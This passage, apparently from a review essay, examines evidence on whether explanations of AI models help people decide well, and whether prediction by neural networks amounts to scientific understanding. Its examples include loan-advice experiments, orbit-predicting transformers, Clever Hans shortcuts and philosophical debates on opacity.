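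Feedback could plausibly help, because people can learn what a reliable explanation looks like only by seeing how cases turn out. But the comparison can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies that provided feedback may also have used different tasks, participants and models, any of which could account for the better results.

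The study by Bansal and colleagues shows how this could happen. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the analysis, lists all three of the study's tasks among those with feedback. Bansal and colleagues also deliberately matched the model's accuracy to people's, which makes it easier for the two together to do better than either alone. In their study, people who had feedback and explanations did no better than people who had feedback and only a confidence figure. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, the largest harm from explanations came from a paper by Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues, who also gave feedback in at least one experiment.

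To check whether other characteristics of the studies could explain their result, Berger and colleagues added them to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. That is reassuring, but this method can't account for several differences at once or for differences nobody recorded. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone. In the published paper, the researchers describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

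Even if feedback works, some people can't get it. A loan officer may wait years to see a borrower default, and he doesn't find out whether the applicants he refused would have repaid. A radiologist gets biopsy results mainly for the patients she sends for a biopsy. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### The feeling of having understood

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to write out how they work. They called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021 among non-technical users given SHAP explanations, who felt less sure that they understood a model after having to answer questions about it.

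The illusion could be why explanations make people accept wrong advice. Someone who reads that income and credit history were the main reasons for a prediction may feel she now understands the model and stop looking for mistakes, even though she may have learned little about when it fails.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting people ask questions about explanations helps them decide better. Its 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. One chat was scripted, another was scripted and also steered people back to their own reasons,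 and the third was run by GPT-4.

The two middle columns of the results table are approximate and are calculated from the published figures for accuracy and agreement. The last column covers cases where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong.

| Interface | Accuracy | Final answer matched right advice | Final answer matched wrong advice | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
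| Advice only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Every interface with explanations made people agree more with the model, and agreement with wrong advice rose at least as much as agreement with right advice. With explanations, people who had been right abandoned their answer far more often, especially in the group that used the language model. That group spent about an hour on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only the advice, so haste doesn't explain the result. It was also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the model.

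He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth is the likely cause. Participants who felt they understood the model well did tend to rely on it too much. But the researchers didn't measure the illusion, for example by asking people to rate their understanding before and after having to explain the model. Participants may instead have found the fluent text persuasive, or assumed that a system with so many answers must be competent.

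### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept explanations too readily, when they see the advice may matter more than how well it is displayed. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that people have to think. In their experiment with 199 participants, some had to give their own answer before the advice appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation at once, though they still followed it too often. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so a hospital that chose its software based on its doctors' preferences might reject those designs.

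The apartment experiments give some support to the idea that people use explanations better if they commit to an answer first. In the third experiment, people made an estimate before they saw the model, and those who could read its weights were better at correcting its errors than similar groups in the first two. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments. Committing first is also not always enough. Everyone in the loan study did so, and most of those with explanations still abandoned right answers for wrong advice.

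Another option is to show the radiologist no advice. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent judgements from people and AI by a statistical rule reliably does better than either alone. A hospital could have the radiologist and the network read each scan separately, and ask a second radiologist to decide when they disagree. Suppose the network is right on 90% of scans, each radiologist is right on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The first radiologist and the network are both right on 76.5% of scans and disagree on 22%. The second radiologist gets 85% of those disagreements right, so the final decision is correct on about 95% of all scans. The gain will be smaller if all three tend to miss the same tumours, and the hospital can measure how often they do from scans whose outcome it already knows.

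## Predicting well and understanding

A hospital that combines the separate judgements of two radiologists and a neural network by a fixed rule may diagnose more lung tumours correctly, but nobody there will understand lung cancer any better. Predicting and understanding clearly differ here, but the difference is hard to define. Explanatory understanding means grasping why something is the case, which includes being able to say what would follow if things were different. That is itself a kind of prediction, so we can't define understanding simply by contrast with predicting.

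### Hempel's thesis and the flagpole

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanations and predictions have the same form. Both start from general laws L and particular conditions C and derive an event E:

L₁, …, Lₘ and C₁, …, Cₙ, therefore E.

An astronomer can use the same calculation to predict next year's eclipse and, a year later, to explain it. On this view, explanation and prediction differ only in whether we already know that the event happened.

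Other philosophers found arguments that have this form but explain nothing. The best known comes from Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ,

where θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 30°, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres, and the pole's height helps to explain the shadow's length. But the formula also gives h = s × tan θ, so someone who measures the shadow can deduce the height just as rigorously. The shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Somebody built it that way.

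A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand won't produce a storm. Philosophers such as James Woodward have therefore argued that an explanation must identify something that would change the outcome if we changed it. A sailor can use the reading alone to decide whether to stay in port, without learning how storms form.

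Hempel later left open whether every good prediction could serve as an explanation, but he still held that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven disputed that claim too. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, so syphilis explains why a patient has it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor would have predicted that this patient wouldn't. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation. That use of the word is defensible, but it would rule out many explanations that doctors and historians give.

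### Two cultures of statistics

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described a similar division among statisticians. One group assumes that a certain kind of formula produced the data, estimates the numbers in it, and reads those numbers as facts about the world. The other treats the process behind the data as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first group, and he sided with the second. He warned that conclusions drawn from a formula describe the formula's mechanism, not nature's, and that if the formula predicts badly, we have little reason to think the two are alike.

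Accuracy is a useful check on a formula, but it often isn't enough to choose between rivals. Breiman imagined a statistician who wants the best formula that uses five of thirty variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. As in Rudin's case for readable models, many of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. The statistician David Cox objected that scientists often want predictions about conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays. Testing a formula on held-out data from the old conditions doesn't measure how well it predicts under new ones.

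Galit Shmueli showed in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the true model may not even be the most accurate one. The expected squared error of a prediction is

σ² + bias² + variance.

The first term, σ², is noise that no model can remove. Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change with a different sample. Someone who wants the truth tries to remove the bias, but someone who only wants accuracy should accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

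Suppose that y really is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, and a statistician leaves out x₂. For new cases with the same inputs as the old ones, the smaller model predicts better on average if

n × β₂² × s² × (1 − r²) < σ²,

where n is the number of cases, s is the spread of x₂, and r is the correlation between the two inputs. With β₂ = 0.2, s = 1, r = 0.9 and σ = 1, this holds for any sample of up to 131 cases. In a contest judged only on accuracy, the true model would therefore tend to lose to one in which x₂ has no effect, until the statistician collected more data.

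### What a person who understands can do

Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, contains no contradictions and is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put numbers into PV = nRT gets the right pressure without seeing why it rises.

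Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientist as well as the theory, since a theory may be intelligible to a specialist but not to a student.

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists six abilities that come with understanding why something is so. Applied to the can, they are:

1. following someone else's explanation of why the pressure rose
2. explaining it in one's own words
3. concluding, from the fact that the can was hot, that its pressure rose
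4. drawing the matching conclusion in a similar case, for instance that a cold night will lower the pressure in a tyre
5. naming the heat as the reason, given that the pressure rose
6. naming the reason in a similar case, such as a tyre that is soft in the morning

Someone who has only heard from a teacher that heat raises the pressure in a tyre may know that it's true and still be unable to apply it.

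Neither account mentions a feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout has argued that the feeling is a poor guide, because overconfidence and hindsight can produce it even when an explanation is false. The abilities Hills describes have the advantage that other people can test them.

### A lookup table and a student with a good memory

Testing abilities leads to a dilemma. If understanding just means giving correct answers, any sufficiently good predictor understands. If it takes something more, we have to say what that is and how anyone could detect it.

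A student who has memorised the answers to 200 old exam questions will get full marks if the examiners reuse those questions, even if she doesn't understand the subject. Someone who thinks correct answers are enough for understanding can reply that the exam was too narrow, and that new questions would expose her. This reply works for students, because no student can memorise the answer to every question.

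A machine might answer every question correctly without understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described one that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. Nobody could build it, but smaller tables are easy to make. Addition modulo 113, the task of the small network that adds on a circle, has only 12,769 possible questions. A table with 12,769 lines answers them all correctly, so no new question remains that could expose a failure. We could add lines for explanations and answers to what-if questions, and for any exam of finite length, some table would get full marks.

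The table shows that correct answers are not enough for understanding. It gives the same sums as the network, but its lines are unconnected, so a misprint in one would not affect the others or be detectable from them. The table has no way of working answers out. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, develops this idea into a definition of understanding for both machines and people. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities in the target, has a stable connection with it, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. A table is just a list, so it has no understanding, while other systems have it to varying degrees.

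Freeborn's definition requires less than de Regt or Hills do. It distinguishes a model from a list better than it distinguishes a good explanation from a useful correlation. For example, the rule "when the barometer falls, expect a storm" is much shorter than a list of storms and predicts them well, but it doesn't explain them. Freeborn accepts that meeting his conditions may not be enough for the kind of understanding that comes with a causal explanation.

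Researchers can look for signs that a network understands a task, beyond predicting well, in two ways. They can examine its internals for a compact mechanism, as they did with networks trained on modular addition. They can also give it a new task with only a few examples, since a system that has learned a rule should need fewer examples than one that must memorise each answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

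Good results on new cases rule out pure memorising, but they don't show which rule a system has learned. Around 1904 a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Berlin for answering sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw people relax.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues named such systems after the horse. They examined a classifier, of a type older than deep networks, that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. Heatmaps showed that it often responded to the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of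 a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse. The test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

John Zech and colleagues found a medical version in 2018. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% of the scans showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. A network could identify a scan's source more than 99.9% of the time. On new scans from the same two sources, the pneumonia network ranked a scan with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. Ranking the scans by source alone would have scored 86%. On scans from a third source, in Indiana, the pneumonia network's score fell to 82%.

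These shortcuts are real regularities in the data, and much shorter than a full list of the data. They fail Freeborn's condition of a stable connection, because the tag goes with horses only in one collection of photographs. But a researcher can't check that condition by looking at the network alone, and has to find out how the pictures were gathered.

### A network that predicts orbits

Orbits allow a cleaner test, because physicists know the correct explanation. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

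F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits as Kepler did had also picked up Newton's mechanics.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' small pull on one another. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, the units that a language model predicts. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared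 error was about a thousand times smaller than that of assuming the planet stayed still.

The network can't have made these predictions from a lookup table, because finding a planet's next position from its last two at this precision would take 7,000⁴ lines, or about 2.4 quadrillion. It must have learned something more compact, but that might not be Newton's mechanics.

Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, said in MIT's article *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "even defining what understanding means was a challenge." The researchers addressed this by looking at what the network does with a little new information. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learning system has to favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, the state of an orbit (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities)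 determines everything about it at a given moment. A network that had learned this mechanics should favour rules based on the state.

The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. Make up 100 small datasets, each of which gives 100 points on orbits a value calculated from the state by a simple formula.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task.
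3. Have all 100 copies predict values for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how close the two predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The measure in step 4 is

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m(x) is one copy's prediction for the orbit x. If two orbits have nearly the same state, the made-up formulas give them nearly the same value, so I should be close to zero. For this network it often wasn't. The copies gave different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

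### Five laws of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues then had the network predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and looked for the law its predictions followed, using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies.

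| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance. The fourth adds a distance to the inverse of a mass, which is as meaningless as adding metres to kilograms. Other networks may have the same problem. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports that networks built to fill in tables of numbers interpolate physical data well but show no sign of using the rule that units must match.

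The network's predictions probably didn't follow Newton's law closely enough for the search to find it. The five formulas shouldn't be read as five laws of gravitation inside the network, because a formula search returns something for any set of numbers, and if the predictions are poor, a slightly different sample can produce a quite different formula. With the oracle's predictions, from the same number of examples, the search found the correct law all five times.

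But the oracle had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work it out from a list of positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

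They also tried three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model an orbit with ten true values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training texts. The experiment was small, with only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. But it illustrates Hills's distinction between having heard an explanation and being able to use it in a new case.

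A language model could also pass such a test by recognising the situation and recalling the law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) avoids this by using invented worlds, where a model must find the local law and explain it in words, and it grades the law and the explanation separately. In one world, a model proposed that gravity falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r².

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn only enough about the underlying state to do the task it was trained on. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to draw the board, the boards they drew often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board.

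### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Three years earlier, another network had led its makers to the right formula. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used thirty years of NASA data on 31 bodies, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network calculates a force between every pair of bodies, adds up the forces on each body, and divides the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. It also makes the force of A on B equal and opposite to the force of B on A. These rules are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the adjustable number must act as a mass, and the network has to learn how the force depends on masses and distance.

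Lemos and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression on that one component. The search tried over a hundred million formulas, and the best had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. When they replaced the component with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

The two studies are compatible. Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because of what they had built in, including the laws of motion and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. Newton had to find the laws of motion as well. The result from Lemos and colleagues shows that a network can help scientists fill a gap in a theory they mostly have, but not that it can arrive at such a theory through prediction alone.

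### Whether the test destroyed what it was looking for

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage what a researcher wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and also tested the network without changing its weights, by looking for a weighted sum of the activations in one layer that matches the true force. The table shows the results on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

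| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the deeper layers, but mass was not. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star. The explanation is less convincing for the five nonsensical formulas, since the stars in that larger dataset ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun.

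The correlation of 0.91 still seriously challenges the idea that the network had learned nothing about forces. It is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 50 sets. The formula they recovered is only partly right, since it contains 1/r² but adds it to a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by the masses. The main difficulty is that a quantity can be read from a network that never uses it. Internò and colleagues trained their weighted sum on true forces, so they showed that the network contains the information, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network uses it when learning something new.

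*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between containing physical information and predicting with it. The researchers trained transformers of about the same size on orbits, and made some of them learn physical quantities alongside the next position. Learning angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But making a physical quantity easier to read from a network did not always make the network's long forecasts more reliable.

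Fine-tuning can also mislead by teaching a network the very thing being tested for. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly and from which no weighted sum could recover the energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the networks learned the energy during the test. The orbit result is therefore good evidence that prediction had not prepared the network to learn about forces from the data it received, but weaker evidence about what the network contained before fine-tuning.

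### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the network's design. It divides the coordinates into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two. The published network had only partly learned which bins lie next to each other, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to make the models more robust, and varied how many past positions each could see.

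Newton's mechanics needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration or something equivalent to it. One that sees a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

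The networks' activations matched this. With two positions, a weighted sum of the activations recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred positions, it recovered the shape better than the force. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. As in Shmueli's example, someone who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the one further from the causal explanation.

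An ellipse is a real regularity, and finding it was an achievement for Kepler, so it would be too harsh to say that a network that fits one understands nothing about orbits. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another predictive model whose internal frequencies follow Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit. But Newton's laws, unlike Kepler's, can be used to predict what would happen to the Earth if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks need a mechanism like Newton's to predict cases very unlike their training data.

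This also matters to people who care only about results. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that the US spends about 250 times as much on its main science agencies as on its arts agency, and that the beauty of understanding is not the reason. If useful predictions came without understanding, the public would probably not mind. The article gives the orbit experiment as a reason not to give up on understanding yet. A network that predicts positions is useful for that task, but engineers have used Newton's law for bridges and rockets, which Newton had no data on.

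The experiments don't show whether other networks, or larger ones, would learn Newton's mechanics from prediction alone. Freeborn thinks deep networks typically have what he calls fractured understanding, a patchwork of rules that each work locally, and the orbit network seems to fit that description. But every test depended on physics that people already knew. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the state, and the researchers who looked inside the networks had to know to look for a force or an ellipse. If nobody had explained a phenomenon, scientists could measure how well a network predicts it, but they wouldn't know which quantities to look for inside the network.

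## Whether scientists can understand the world through a model they do not understand

Philosophers who doubt that deep networks can help anyone understand the world usually argue from opacity:

1. To understand a phenomenon through a model, a person has to understand the model.
2. Nobody understands deep neural networks well enough.
3. So nobody can understand a phenomenon through a deep neural network.

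Few people in this debate claim to understand deep networks well, so the debate is mostly about the first premise. Doboszewski and Elder report that people usually accept it because they think scientists who can't work out why a model gave a certain output will also struggle to get explanations or answers to what-if questions from it.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner discuss an example from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. In 1986, neuroscientists estimated arm movements from brain activity by adding up the directions individual neurons favour, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. A neural network published in 2012 does the same job more accurately, but nobody can grasp how it works. Chirimuuta argues that writing out the network's equations wouldn't help, because they have too many terms, and concludes that neuroscientists must give up understanding to gain accuracy.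 Ratti has a similar worry about cancer genomics. Biologists explain by describing a mechanism, a well-organised arrangement of parts and processes. Machine-learning models do better with more features, but biologists may be unable to match the relations among so many features to a mechanism.

Crook and Kästner give Chirimuuta a good answer by distinguishing how easy a model is to understand from how much it can teach people about a phenomenon. A complicated model may teach them more than a simple one, but somebody still has to interpret it. Sullivan goes further and argues that scientists don't need to understand their networks better than they do now.

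### Schelling's coins

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a city could become segregated through its residents' own preferences, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a board and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the closest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ends up segregated even though the rule allows a coin to stay where it is in the minority. For example, a coin with eight neighbours does not move if three of them match it.

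The model gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation *could* come about. A how-actually explanation would have to show that people in real cities do move for this reason. Nobody had evidence for that when Schelling introduced the model, and researchers found limited support only many years later. If they had found instead that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have explained nothing about real cities, even though the coins would still have moved the same way.

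Sullivan calls this kind of gap "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Studying the model more closely doesn't reduce this uncertainty. People can learn what Schelling's model shows about segregation without following the path of each coin or knowing whether he used a chessboard or a computer.

She accepts, however, that scientists could hardly use the model to explain anything if they knew only that a mixed board goes in and a segregated one comes out. But she thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, because their developers know how they trained them and can use saliency maps to find out roughly what the networks respond to.

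### Three equally opaque networks

To show that link uncertainty matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They used it to predict which of 78 diseases 76,214 patients would develop, and it was about 15% more accurate than rival methods. Its predictions were good for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poor for uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so frequent tests don't distinguish the patients who will develop it. If so, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient gives researchers hypotheses to test but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.

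The second network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already had extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks doctors can use this network to understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which made up most of the training images.

The third is a 2018 network by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating sites. Shown five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. For women the figure was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and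 other research is evidence against the theory. According to Sullivan, the network, however accurate, therefore gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

The comparison strongly supports the claim that evidence about the link matters. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare networks backed by equally good evidence but with different degrees of opacity. It is also unclear how much the melanoma network explains. A doctor can use it to justify a biopsy, but it doesn't show why the mole became cancerous.

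### Success that nobody can explain

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty limits understanding, but they think that opacity does too. They point out that Schelling chose the rule for his coins and proposed it as the cause of segregation. Only the movements of particular coins remained hidden. With a deep network, scientists know the training procedure but not the rule that the network has learned, from which they might learn something about disease.

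They also question whether Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of any disease. Schelling's model describes a possible cause of segregation, but Deep Patient shows only that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records.

Their main objection is that the success of deep networks is itself a brute fact that nobody can explain. For simpler models, statisticians can often explain good performance on new cases with a bound of roughly this form:

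error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + capacity.

Capacity here measures how well models of that type can fit labels assigned at random. If they can't fit random labels, a model of that type that fits the real ones has probably found a genuine pattern. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorise random labels. Their capacity is therefore close to its maximum, and the bound only limits their error to about 100%. Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on real labels. Theorists have since made progress in explaining this, but mostly for simplified models.

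If scientists don't know why a network succeeds, they can't rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma in those records had died less often because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

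Räz and Beisbart hope that theorems about performance on new cases would help exclude such models. Standard theorems would probably not be enough, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. If the hospital kept giving asthma patients extra care, the model would still predict correctly.

A better reply to the suggestion that the asthma case is only a matter of link uncertainty is that reducing this uncertainty often requires understanding the model better. To find out whether the features a network uses have a stable connection with a disease, researchers first have to know which features it uses. However, they may only need to know whether covering a tag on an X-ray changes the network's output.

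### What an explanation requires

In a later paper, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, asks what else a scientist would need. His example is a set of networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained to predict the weather in 2021. The networks used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, but their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European physics-based model, and more recent networks have beaten such models. Suppose that a meteorologist runs a network of this kind and it predicts a thunderstorm. For her to understand why the storm occurs, Beisbart requires that:

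- she has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information
- the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects
- she accepts it
- she can use it to draw conclusions, for instance about slightly different conditions
- she has good reasons for accepting it

These conditions are broad enough to fit several philosophical theories of explanation. What the network provides is an argument of this form:

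1. At an earlier time, temperature, pressure and so on had the values x.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones as the function f says.
3. So at the later time they will have the values y.

The second step contains the entire network. The function f may represent the physical laws of moving air or only combine useful correlations, and the meteorologist can't tell which. So she has no explanation to accept or use, even if the network contains one.

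A traditional weather simulation is also far too long for a scientist to follow, but its programmers wrote the equations of fluid motion into it, so she knows that it contains relevant laws. Because the simulation is opaque in Humphreys's sense too, Beisbart concludes that this kind of opacity isn't the main obstacle to understanding. Scientists lack a description of what the network does in terms of air and heat instead of units and weights. This problem is more than link uncertainty, because they can have excellent evidence that a network tracks the weather without knowing whether it contains an explanation.

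With practice, the meteorologist might learn to anticipate what the network will predict. Beisbart would count this as some degree of objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, even if only by correlation. He denies that it is explanatory understanding, because her guesses don't rest on an explanation.

He allows an exception when scientists look inside a network and find variables they already know to be explanatory, as in the orbit study that recovered Newton's law of gravitation. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

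Scientists can also learn about causes by running a model with and without a possible cause. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger examined a model made of many decision trees that had learned how the Earth's temperature relates to influences on its energy balance. It reproduced the observed warming only when the human influences were included. This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If an effect disappears when only one factor changes, that factor is at least part of the cause.

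The method works only if changing the factor doesn't change the other causes. For instance, a network that receives barometer readings but not air pressure might predict a storm if researchers lowered the reading. They have to know enough about the weather not to mistake the reading for a cause of the storm. But they don't need to look inside the network, so on this point Beisbart's analysis supports Sullivan.

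### Opaque models as a source of ideas

Eamon Duede thinks philosophers worry about opacity because they imagine scientists publishing a network's outputs as findings. He relies on the distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. A mathematician might use a network to notice that two properties of knots are related, then guess a theorem and prove it. The proof doesn't refer to the network, so the network's opacity can't weaken it.

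Duede is right about justification, but his argument depends on scientists having another way to test the idea. Mathematicians can check a proof, whereas someone who gets an idea about the causes of schizophrenia from Deep Patient may need a trial lasting many years. Opacity is a disadvantage in such cases, because researchers who can't see that an idea came from a shortcut may waste those years. Duede's view also leaves open whether the network provided any understanding or only helped mathematicians find a theorem that did.

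### When a perfect explanation of a perfect model is wrong about the world

*Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners*, a 2026 paper, claims that explanation methods let people extract causal structure from models. Oh and Jin argue that this doesn't follow, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

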